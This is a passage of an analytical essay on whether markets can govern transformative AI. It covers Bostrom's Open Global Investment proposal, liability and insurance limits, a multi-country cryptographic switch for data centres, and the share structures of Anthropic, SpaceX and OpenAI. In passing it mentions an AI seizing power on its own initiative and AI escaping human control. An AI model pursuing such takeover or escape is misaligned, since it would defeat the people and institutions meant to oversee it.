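# Whether markets can govern transformative AI

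## What would it mean to govern transformative AI through markets?

Governing AI through markets means using ownership, prices and competition to steer the companies that build it, and relying less on direct orders from officials. Some proposals would sell shares in AI developers to investors around the world, some would make developers carry insurance or hold permits, and some would have private regulators compete for developers' business. Nearly all keep some role for government, which is one reason critics suspect the proposals of relabelling the existing economy.

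"Transformative AI" has several definitions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four, the earliest from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 applied the term to future AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it, roughly, for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level) that would profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. Bostrom's definition therefore covers AI that could transform society, while Karnofsky's covers only AI that does. The difference matters for governance because a limit on a dangerous system is of little use unless it takes effect before the damage is done. In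 their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe what such AI might be with a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: a "country of geniuses in a data center". By this they mean millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest human minds in virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster.

The term "governance" is no better settled. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, found 101 definitions for 69 terms describing advanced AI, and nine more terms for the tools of intervention, including "governance". Here, governance means the arrangements that limit AI development, make sure developers keep to those limits, and settle who benefits from the result and who is accountable for it. Bostrom names twelve objectives that such arrangements might serve, from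 democratic oversight to free enterprise, and concedes that no structure can fully achieve them all. A shorter list of tasks is a better test of any mechanism, because one can ask who would carry out each task.

1. Setting limits on risk. Somebody has to decide how much danger to the public is tolerable, and which systems no one may build or release.
2. Checking compliance. Outsiders have to be able to see whether a developer keeps within the limits. This is harder than it sounds: as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a regulator cannot observe what went into a model's training, and a firm that deals with another firm's AI agent cannot observe whether anyone controls that agent well.
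3. Stopping a project. Somebody needs the power to halt work that breaks the limits, including when the owners stand to lose a great deal by it.
4. Distributing the gains, both within the developer's home country and beyond it.
5. Answering to the people affected. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, speak of a "democratic deficit" where governments rely on industry for technical standards, since such standards contain value judgements that publicly accountable bodies ought to make.

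The last two tasks belong on the list even though they have little to do with safety in the narrow sense. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists income distribution and decision-making power alongside safety risks among its nine "Grand Challenges". A mechanism can also do well at one task and nothing for another. An insurer may price a danger accurately but have no reason to share anyone's profits with the public. Broad share ownership may spread the profits without showing small shareholders what happens inside the laboratory.

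### Ownership, prices and hired oversight

A market mechanism steers conduct through ownership, prices or competition for customers, usually within rules that a state has set. Shares exist because of company law, and a permit has a price only because a government has capped the thing permitted. Market and state are therefore not entirely separate options. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that theorists have treated AI governance as a choice between the two, and offers collective management of shared resources as a further possibility. The market proposals differ in the point at which they bring the market in.

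One group of proposals works through ownership of AI developers. The leading example is Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, in which corporations open to investors worldwide build AGI under government rules. Another is public funds that hold AI shares for citizens. Shareholders receive the profits and, depending on the class of share, can vote. These schemes are naturally suited to distributing the profits from AI. Bostrom relies on the state to stop a project. He calls government rules "the other half of the picture", and a host government could shut down work on more advanced models until the company met the government's safety standards.

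Other proposals put a price on danger, which gives companies a financial reason to reduce it. Under legal liability, a company pays after harm has occurred. With insurance, it pays a premium beforehand, based on an estimate of the harm. With tradable permits, it pays for the activity itself, whether or not anything goes wrong, and the total is capped. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies this approach from emissions policy to AI and aims to promote accessibility and sustainability.

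Hadfield and Clark would instead create a market in oversight. Governments would license private regulators and require developers to buy the services of one. They would also set the goals, and the regulators would use market incentives and industry research to find technical methods of reaching them. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, because developers would be paying their own regulators.

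These devices can be combined. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) compares insurance with regulatory markets, tax incentives for safety and schemes of shared liability among AI firms. Trout prefers insurance because it already has experienced firms and a mature body of regulation, while most of the alternatives have neither and would have to develop them. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, so the preference is unsurprising, but the reason still deserves consideration.

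### Turning AI risk into financial risk

Trout's list also includes *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), by Philip Moreira Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin, which comes nearest to a general statement of the approach. They use "market governance" to mean mechanisms that tie the risks of AI to financial risk, so that people who supply money, insurance or contracts have their own reasons to care how a developer behaves. They examine four channels. Insurers need to understand a risk to price it. Auditors can verify what a company says about itself without publishing its trade secrets. Large buyers, such as the American military with its budget of $916 billion a year, write standards into their procurement contracts. Investors carry out due diligence, examining a company's finances, legal exposure and technology before deciding whether to invest.

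All four depend on information, so Tomei, Jain and Franklin propose standardised disclosure. A developer might, for instance, report each quarter how much computing power it spent on training, on safety work and on running its models. If every developer reported in the same form, insurers and pension funds could compare them, and the careful ones would be able to raise capital more cheaply. The researchers recognise the risk of "safety washing", in which companies improve their reports without changing their practices, and they blame inconsistent metrics for the same problem in environmental investing. They would use market governance alongside regulation, and expressly do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society's interests.

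Their example of due diligence shows why the concession is needed. By their figures, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and settlements and reduced its market value by $105 billion, or 55%. Investors then pressed the company for fuller disclosure, and Tomei, Jain and Franklin credit this pressure with substantial improvements in safety and corporate governance. But the pressure came only after the spill, and it came because shareholders bore the costs. BP was large enough to cover them, since those figures imply it was worth about $190 billion before the spill, roughly three times what it had to pay. Procurement also has a gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some leading developers do not sell to government agencies, and finds it uncertain how far insurers, investors and business customers would supply the missing demand for audits. It treats direct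 mandates as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak, but acknowledges that they could burden innovators for little gain in safety.

Market forces are weakest where the harm falls on people outside the transaction. Economists call costs and benefits to such people externalities, and prices do not reflect them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the economist Arthur Pigou, whose examples were factory smoke as a harm and the spread of knowledge as a benefit. Pigou defended taxes as a way to bring private costs into line with social ones. Disclosure does not do this, because an investor who reads an honest report of a danger to strangers may learn nothing about the value of the investment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches the usual conclusion that where externalities are large and outsiders can see little, liability rules have to restore the incentive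 that disclosure cannot.

### A release that pays its owners

Liability has a limit, however, and for transformative AI that limit may be low compared with the harm. In a hypothetical case, a developer worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by releasing a new model, but the release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $50 trillion of harm. The law makes the developer liable for all of the harm, and the courts work perfectly.

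| | Owners | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected result | $10 billion gain | $480 billion loss |
| Chance of catastrophe at which the release stops paying | 2% | 0.04% |

The owners' column stops at $1 trillion because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they have put into a company but need not pay its debts from their other wealth. The company hands over everything it has, which covers a fiftieth of the damage, and the victims bear the rest. For any chance of catastrophe between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 50, the release makes the owners richer on average and society poorer. (The table leaves out benefits to users beyond what they pay. If these came to more than $480 billion, the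 release would be worth its risk, though the owners' sums would be no better a guide to that.)

Lawyers call a party in this position "judgment-proof" because it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such parties take up dangerous activities too often and take too little care when engaged in them. In one of the paper's examples, somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In another, an electric utility with assets of $100 million can lose no more than that amount, so it may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

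To formalise the second distortion, let *x* be the cost of precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given those precautions, and *L* the harm. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. An injurer who is neutral towards risk, faces strict liability (liability regardless of fault) and has assets *y* smaller than *L* will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead. In the illustration, *y* is a fiftieth of *L*. A safety measure that cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $250 billion to society but only $5 billion to the owners, who would decline it if it cost $6 billion.

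Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a party that takes proper care owes nothing. The developer's owners might spend $8 billion on required precautions to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, but they would not spend $30 billion, even where the public interest clearly called for it. Shavell (2005) later analysed two remedies, a minimum level of assets and compulsory liability insurance, but neither would be easy to scale to $50 trillion.

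How far this applies to actual AI companies is debatable. Trout reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental liability, but doubts that it is the main distortion in AI. Using figures from mid-2025, he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion liability, while many start-ups plausibly could not. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same weakness in smaller, young companies that sell automated legal help to thousands of users and could not cover even a fraction of the losses from a systematic error. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. He concludes that the race for market share distorts their choices at least as much as any shortage of assets.

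That is a fair point about motives, but $20 billion is Trout's figure for the most that commercial insurers could feasibly cover, not a forecast of the harm transformative AI might do. Even the largest companies in the world could not pay for a $50 trillion harm, so they are judgment-proof too. Competition makes matters worse in the illustration, because a developer that holds back gives up its $20 billion, and a rival may take both the money and the risk.

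The illustration also omits the harm that the catastrophe would do to shareholders' own lives and other property, and including it strengthens the case for markets. Bostrom expects an AGI company's owners to care about its effects on them beyond their dividends. If the owners together bore 2% of the $50 trillion in harm this way, their expected loss would double to $20 billion and the release would no longer be profitable for them. A handful of founders might well bear less than 2%, while investors spread across the whole world would probably bear more. Those investors could stop the release only if they learned of the danger in time and had the votes to act on it.

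## What does the Open Global Investment proposal contain?

Bostrom published the Open Global Investment (OGI) model as a working paper in July 2025 and revised it that August, adding an appendix on the legal strength of property rights. A copy of his home page that the Longterm Wiki stored in April 2026 still lists it as a working paper. He offers the model for comparison with others and disclaims any strong conviction that it is right. It has five components:

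1. Corporations build AGI and encourage people and institutions around the world to buy their shares.
2. Legal and practical devices reduce the risk of expropriation, meaning that a government takes the owners' property openly or through taxes and rules with the same effect.
3. The corporations adopt stronger internal governance than large companies usually have.
4. A government sets the rules for responsible AI development, and may go as far as a partnership with the company.
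5. States add international agreements and other measures, to whatever extent these prove desirable and feasible.

Most of the proposal's detail concerns shareholding and expropriation. The other components are open-ended enough that supporters of strict AI licensing and supporters of almost no regulation could both accept them.

Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. Property law is old and well tested, so he expects it to hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the company, offer rival states an alternative to hostility, and spread the profits somewhat further. Finally, the model is close enough to present practice that companies and governments might adopt it before AGI arrives. Critics of its capitalist character object to this closeness.

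The argument about powerful owners relies on self-interest. Bostrom compares it to what multinational companies do when they build expensive projects in countries where the rule of law is uncertain. They bring in prominent local business families as co-investors, because a government is slower to seize what its own elite partly owns.

### AGI Corp

The worked example is a single American company called "AGI Corp". It lists its shares on a stock exchange, either as an ordinary corporation or as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Individuals, pension funds and state investment funds buy the shares, and charities with a mission to benefit humanity ideally hold a significant portion. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of America's rivals, may also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

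Every share earns a part of the profits, but voting power depends on the share's class. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000, though Bostrom chose these numbers only for illustration. Anyone in the world might buy Class A shares, while Classes B and C could be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders might receive Class C shares. The American government could then offer voting power to countries in exchange for cooperation on AI rules.

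Suppose AGI Corp issues 1 billion Class A shares, 1 million Class C shares and no Class B shares, and that Class A and Class C each carry 1 billion votes in total. The Class C holders would have half the votes but earn only about 0.1% of the profits, and one more Class C share would give them a majority. A country outside the framework that reached the 20% ceiling with only Class A shares would earn 20% of the profits but have about 10% of the votes, so the ceiling on shareholding is a poor guide to influence.

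Bostrom would ideally have both profits and votes widely spread, but share classes with unequal voting rights make it easy for a company to spread only the profits. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters when the company went public in November 2026. Insiders at SpaceX, which owns xAI, hold shares with ten votes each, according to Whitehead in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*.

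Bostrom considers why Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private when he wrote. The cost of complying with stock-market rules, around $100 million a year, hardly matters to companies of that size. They had more reason to fear that compulsory disclosure would reveal their plans to competitors, and that outside investors would press for changes. To get around these problems, he suggests that a listed holding company could own a large part of a private developer, the American securities regulator could waive some rules, or the developer could list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise disclosure.

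These devices would bring in more owners, but those owners would know less about the company. They could not act on a danger that the company had no duty to disclose, no matter how much a catastrophe would harm them.

### One company or several

Bostrom calls the version with a single leading company OGI-1 and the version with several OGI-N, and does not choose between them. Under OGI-1, governments help AGI Corp get far ahead. They might give it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips, and waive competition law so it can buy those rivals. In a stricter variant, the United States would make it illegal to run an AGI project without a licence and issue only one. OGI-N includes none of these measures and is much closer to the present industry.

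The case for a single company is that it could stop without being overtaken. If a developer with a long lead found that its systems had reached a dangerous level, it could pause while its researchers tested new safeguards. A developer that paused with rivals close behind would lose its position to a less careful one. If five companies each had an 80% chance of declining to build a dangerous system, and decided independently, the chance that all five would decline is only about one in three.

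Competition between companies lowers prices, so more of the gains reach users, and no single board holds so much power. Investors who cannot guess which company will succeed can buy shares in all of them. Bostrom thinks the choice between competition and a single project depends on how one views AGI. Competition is usually good for an ordinary general-purpose technology, but a technology that could escape human control may need one closely coordinated project.

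The choice affects the rest of the proposal more than his neutrality suggests. Under OGI-1, the Class C holders of one company would control the only leading AGI project, so the distribution of votes would matter a great deal. OGI-1 would also be harder to set up. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, a summary for aisafety.info, estimates that either version would take months, while a government or international project would take years. That is plausible for OGI-N, which mostly exists already, but less so for OGI-1. Merging or suppressing every competitor of one chosen company would need new law, and the competitors would fight it.

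### Protecting investors from the host government

Foreigners will not put large sums into AGI Corp if they expect the United States to take it once it succeeds. Bostrom compares AI developers with defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which remain private although the government is their main customer, vets their staff and can compel them to put its orders first. Contractors protect themselves by lobbying and by placing factories in important political districts. AGI companies may find this harder, because they would make huge profits while employing few people, and the public may blame them for unemployment. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that nationalisation does not seem very likely on the current path, but that it might be better if AGI were a government project.

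The simplest protection would be for American leaders to pledge, when the company is founded and at intervals afterwards, not to nationalise it, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom would prefer these pledges in statutes and treaties, though he thinks informal ones are better than nothing. The company could also hold some of its intellectual property through overseas firms, much as oil and mining companies protect themselves in unstable countries.

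Placing data centres abroad would give other governments something to seize in return. If Washington took over AGI Corp, it would not get the computers in Japan or Brazil, for example, so it would have less to gain from trying. In an interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom advised countries outside the main AI centres to host data centres as a possible way to "get a seat at the table". But every country that hosts a data centre could expropriate it, and every site is another place where somebody could steal a model. Bostrom would disperse the data centres only as far as security allows, which may not be very far for a system that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

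The most unusual protection is a remote switch that several countries control together. Each of *M* countries receives a cryptographic key and uses it to send regular signed messages to the data centres in the United States. The data centres run only while messages keep arriving from at least *N* countries. If the United States broke its promises to foreign investors, countries could withhold their messages until it kept those promises.

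With nine countries and a threshold of four messages, the data centres would keep running if five countries stopped sending messages. If a sixth stopped too, only three messages would arrive and the data centres would stop. In general, with *M* countries and a threshold of *N* messages, it takes *M − N + 1* countries to stop the data centres. A threshold of nine would give each country a veto, and a threshold of one would require all nine to withdraw. The four-message threshold fits Bostrom's suggestion that no country should be able to halt the project alone, but that any two-thirds of them should be able to.

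The cryptography would be easier to build than the hardware, which would have to resist tampering by a state with plenty of time and physical access. The data centres would be in the United States, and a government determined to take them could try to remove the switch or replace the chips that depend on it. If the scheme worked, the countries holding the keys could stop an AI project without the host government's consent. But Bostrom designed it to protect property, and countries could use the same keys to halt a dangerous project only if enough of them agreed on the danger and were willing to interrupt their own investment.

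### Safety rules and the dual veto

The proposal combines this ownership and control structure with government regulation, but Bostrom leaves the details of the regulation outside the paper. The host government would set safety standards, monitor development and block unsafe products. Other countries would regulate the use of AI within their own borders. They could also press the US government through diplomacy or, if AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, sue the company in American courts for neglecting its purpose.

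A government could therefore adopt all of OGI's ownership measures without limiting how dangerous a system the company may build. Algon rates the model's ability to enforce safety standards as medium, compared with low for the present situation. The higher rating must come from the regulation, since wider shareholding does not create safety standards or inspectors.

Under this ownership structure, AGI Corp could decline to build a system it thought too risky, and the host government could forbid one that the company wanted to build. Bostrom describes this as a kind of "dual veto". A project that the government ran itself would need only the government's approval.

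Two vetoes are safer than one only if the company and the government can disagree. Suppose each would mistakenly approve a dangerous project half the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it a quarter of the time, so the second veto halves the risk. If officials rely entirely on the company's own safety reports, they will make the same mistakes and the risk stays at a half. The same happens if both are desperate to beat China. Under OGI-N, a company can veto only its own project, so only the government can stop every project.

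The government's veto is also hard to reconcile with protecting investors. A long shutdown could destroy the value of AGI Corp as thoroughly as nationalisation would. Investors would want a treaty or statute that compensated them for a shutdown, but a government that had to pay a trillion dollars to stop a project would hesitate to do so. OGI needs a quick way to distinguish safety orders from disguised expropriation.

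Bostrom recognises that AI may advance too fast for ordinary rules, which take time to draft and review, and that many decisions will need judgement from people close to the work. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials posted inside the company, or a permanent oversight board. He concedes that the more deeply the government is involved, the more reassurance shareholders will need.

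The host government has already used its power. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and its publicly available version, Fable. Bostrom had anticipated that a host might restrict foreign sales in this way. Under such restrictions, a foreign investor could own part of an AI company whose best products could not be sold in the investor's country.

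Bostrom acknowledges that OGI has no special answer to an AI that tries to seize power on its own initiative, a problem he thinks every governance model faces. OGI is also the wrong choice for people who want to halt AGI altogether, and Algon notes that a different proposal would suit a pause better. Bostrom intends OGI mainly for the period between now and full superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He expects that governance may then need fundamental changes, and hopes that superintelligent advisers will help design them. But people who hold shares and votes at the end of the first period would enter the next with great wealth and influence, so OGI could have permanent effects even if it is replaced.

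### Is it more equal than nationalisation?

Bostrom argues that the proposal would be more equal than an AGI project publicly owned by the United States, even though people would have to buy their way in, because most of humanity is not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything.

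Economists calculate it from a Lorenz curve, which plots how much of the total the poorest 10% of people hold, then the poorest 20%, and so on. If *B* is the area under the curve, with both axes running from 0 to 1, the coefficient is *G = 1 − 2B*.

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If each American owned an equal stake in the nationalised project and nobody else owned any of it, the Lorenz curve would be flat at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

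Both arrangements are extremely unequal. When a fraction *f* of humanity owns everything in equal shares and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is *1 − f*. A score of 0.90 to 0.92 therefore corresponds to 8% to 10% of humanity owning everything, about twice the American share of the world's population.

The comparison favours nationalisation by assuming that all Americans would have equal stakes and equal influence. Bostrom doubts this, pointing out that even Vice President Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison favours OGI in several other respects.

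The figure for share ownership is an estimate. Bostrom starts from a measured coefficient of 0.889 for global wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, the richest 1% own roughly 35% of all wealth but 54% of listed shares. The size of the increase is a matter of judgement, and the result is sensitive to how many people own no shares. If a fraction *s* of humanity owns shares, and the coefficient among those owners is *g*, the coefficient for everybody is *1 − s(1 − g)*. If *g* were 0.8, for illustration, 40% of humanity would have to own shares, directly or through pensions and funds, to produce a coefficient of 0.92. If only 20% did, the coefficient would be 0.96 and OGI's advantage would disappear.

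The estimate also covers shares in general, whereas founders and early backers may own much more of an AI company than of a typical listed company. Bostrom applies the comparison to influence as well as money, but it holds for influence only if votes are proportional to shares. In the AGI Corp example above, the owners of 0.1% of the shares cast half the votes, which would put the inequality of influence far above 0.92.

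Bostrom replies to worries about inequality that taxes would spread OGI's profits further. This is true, but much of the tax money would go to Americans because, by his own account, the tax on a company's profits goes mainly to the country where it is incorporated. His numbers are a good argument against a project that excludes every country but one, but a much weaker argument against public ownership in general. If countries with a tenth of the world's population owned a project together, and each of their citizens had an equal stake, its Gini coefficient would be 0.90, which is at least as good as his estimate for OGI.

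### Can the United States make a promise that investors believe?

One objection Algon collects is that even the American government may be unable to credibly commit to leaving AGI companies alone. Bostrom answered in 2025 that foreigners still wanted American assets. He cited the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds, which was not high by historical standards. Lenders would have demanded a higher return if they had feared that America would break its word.

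The yield on 30-year US Treasury bonds has since risen. It passed 5.61% on 29 September 2026, a level last seen in 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). Dolan's *US long bonds over 5%* puts the average over the past 30 years at 4.2%. The evidence therefore no longer supports Bostrom as it did, but it does not support his critics either. In The Straits Times' *Global bond selloff rolls on, US 30-year yield at highest since 2004*, a TD Securities strategist attributes most of the rise since March to expectations about the central bank's interest rates, and the rest to economic growth and oil prices. Dolan also notes that foreigners' share of long-term Treasury bonds more than doubled over the past decade, to 14%.

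Bonds are a weak test because a government that pays its debts on time may still be tempted to take over the most valuable and militarily important company in the world.

The appendix that Bostrom added in August 2025 makes the better argument that American law protects property more firmly than it protects international agreements. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. When a statute contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the statute, even if the Senate ratified the treaty. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders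 in American companies can sue under it.

This is a real advantage over a treaty, but the protection has limits. Bostrom acknowledges that emergency laws have allowed the government to freeze or seize foreigners' assets during national security crises. The Constitution also allows the government to take property for public use if it pays compensation, so Washington could lawfully nationalise AGI Corp by buying out the owners at a fair price. A foreign fund with a tenth of a $1 trillion company would receive $100 billion, but the money would not replace its votes, which give it the share in controlling AGI that OGI offers foreigners. The fund would also lose any later rise in value, and would do especially badly if officials learned of a breakthrough before the stock market did.

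In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares, and President Trump said his team would look into giving the public a stake in AI companies (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). In October, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

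Some of these ideas fit OGI better than others. Bostrom explicitly allows a host government to buy shares, so a purchase on ordinary terms would be compatible. According to Algon, he would also accept higher taxes, provided they did not approach 100%. The Sanders tax is below that level, but it singles out a few AI companies, and Bostrom wants governments to renounce "special punitive taxes", among other things. A foreign investor would notice that politicians with very different views were considering claims on these companies, and that one politician's pledge might not bind the next.

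The courts give more reason for confidence. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in August 2026 a federal court in California found that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. An American AI company can evidently still win a case against the US government, but it is much more doubtful that a Chinese state fund could win one during a military crisis.

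### Chinese property rights

Bostrom says that any technologically capable country could host OGI, not only the United States. One objection is that investors in China could not rely on their property rights, because the country restricts foreign investment and exerts significant control over its companies. Algon reports Bostrom's reply that this affects how likely a Chinese version is but leaves open whether one would be desirable. A Chinese company would count as an example of OGI only if foreign investors had reasonably reliable rights in it.

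That is correct as a matter of definition, but one of his three reasons for preferring OGI is that it has a realistic chance of adoption. He cannot set probability aside when the country in question is China and then rely on it when he compares OGI with more ambitious international projects.

The objection is less of a problem for his hopes for relations between the two countries. In the interview with Gulan Media, he described OGI as a form of cross-investment in which Chinese investors would own shares in American AI companies and Americans would own shares in Chinese ones, so each side would gain something from the other's success. Weak property rights in China might limit this investment to one direction. Suppose that whichever country's company reaches AGI first will earn $1 trillion for its shareholders, and the other's will earn nothing.

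| Arrangement | Country | If its company wins | If its rival wins | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-investment | Either | $1,000 billion | $0 | $1,000 billion |
| Each owns 20% of the other's company | Either | $800 billion | $200 billion | $600 billion |
| China owns 20% of the American company only | United States | $800 billion | $0 | $800 billion |
| China owns 20% of the American company only | China | $1,000 billion | $200 billion | $800 billion |

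Investment in only one direction still reduces the gain from winning for both countries, but by half as much as investment in both directions. The price of the shares makes no difference, since the buyer has paid it whoever wins. So OGI could ease the race a little even if no American trusted Chinese shares enough to buy them.

The table covers only money, however. The winner might also gain a decisive military advantage, which a dividend would not make up for. Bostrom accepts that shareholding is not currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, and hopes only that it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. Even this depends on China expecting to keep its 20%. As tension rose, Chinese investors would have more reason to fear that Washington would freeze their shares, and that fear would weaken China's incentive to hold back its own projects.

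## Can shareholders steer an AI company toward safety?

Shareholders can make an AI company safer if they have enough votes to change its decisions and care enough about safety to give up some profit. Bostrom expects worldwide ownership to make investors care, because a catastrophe would hurt them too, but his model also allows shares with very unequal votes. Anthropic showed how unequal votes can be when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

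Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Anthropic sold 956.4 million shares and its seven co-founders sold another 23.6 million, all at $83 each. Investors in New York, London and Tokyo competed for the shares, and demand was nearly seven times the supply. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and its value reached about $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. In its fundraising, Anthropic is close to Bostrom's AGI Corp.

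### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes five classes of share. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that a company ordinarily puts to its shareholders.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
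| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect any result. Each of the seven founders also has 1.6% of the total vote through Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which brings the group to about 61%. Their stake in the profits is only about 10%.

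The buyers in the offering got much less voting power. An investor who bought all 980 million shares on sale, for $81 billion, would have had between 6% and 7% of the general votes. This estimate assumes there are about 7.4 billion Class A shares, based on the founders' percentages.

The founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could control a majority of the company's votes. If the founders cannot form a majority, for example because one has left and the other six are evenly split, the share follows the split among Class A holders. This is the only situation in which public shareholders are likely to decide anything.

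The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the founders. It elects four of the seven directors, while the founders and Class A holders elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit notes, and would have to act through the directors it elects.

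That is still much more power than the public has. If Anthropic were about to release a dangerous model, the founders could stop the release as managers, and the trust could replace directors who refused to intervene, while Class A holders could sell their shares.

The trust's power is also limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, and doubts that it is one for AI safety. The list of trustees supports that doubt, though a former central banker may be better than an AI researcher at saying no to a chief executive.

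### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Its structure is more conventional than Anthropic's. A Reuters article in The Straits Times contrasts Elon Musk's concentrated control of SpaceX with Anthropic's group of seven.

SpaceX's insiders hold shares with ten votes each. If everyone else has one vote per share, insiders who own a fraction *f* of the company have *10f / (10f + 1 − f)* of the votes, which is a majority once *f* passes one eleventh, or about 9%. Insiders in such a company can sell most of their shares and stay in charge, but not nearly all of them. At Anthropic, the founders' control depends much less on their wealth. By Lichtenberg's account, each could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote.

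In its restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation owned about 26% of the company at that point and Microsoft owned about 27%, so the foundation's control came from its special rights over the board. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a large financial interest in the company it supervises. Its money is for charitable purposes, but it can still lose many billions of dollars by ordering a long pause. OpenAI has no plans to list before 2027, so the public cannot yet buy even a minority of the votes on an exchange.

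All three companies have raised money from a wide range of investors and kept control in a narrow group, with little difficulty. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Among technology listings since 1980, companies with several classes returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. Founders with promising companies are in the best position to demand control, so this does not mean that weak shareholder rights cause good returns. But investors who want to make money have had little reason to insist on voting rights.

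### The inequality of votes

This concentration undermines Bostrom's argument that OGI would be more equal than an American state project. He gives Gini coefficients of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a nationalised project, but these measure influence only if votes are proportional to shares.

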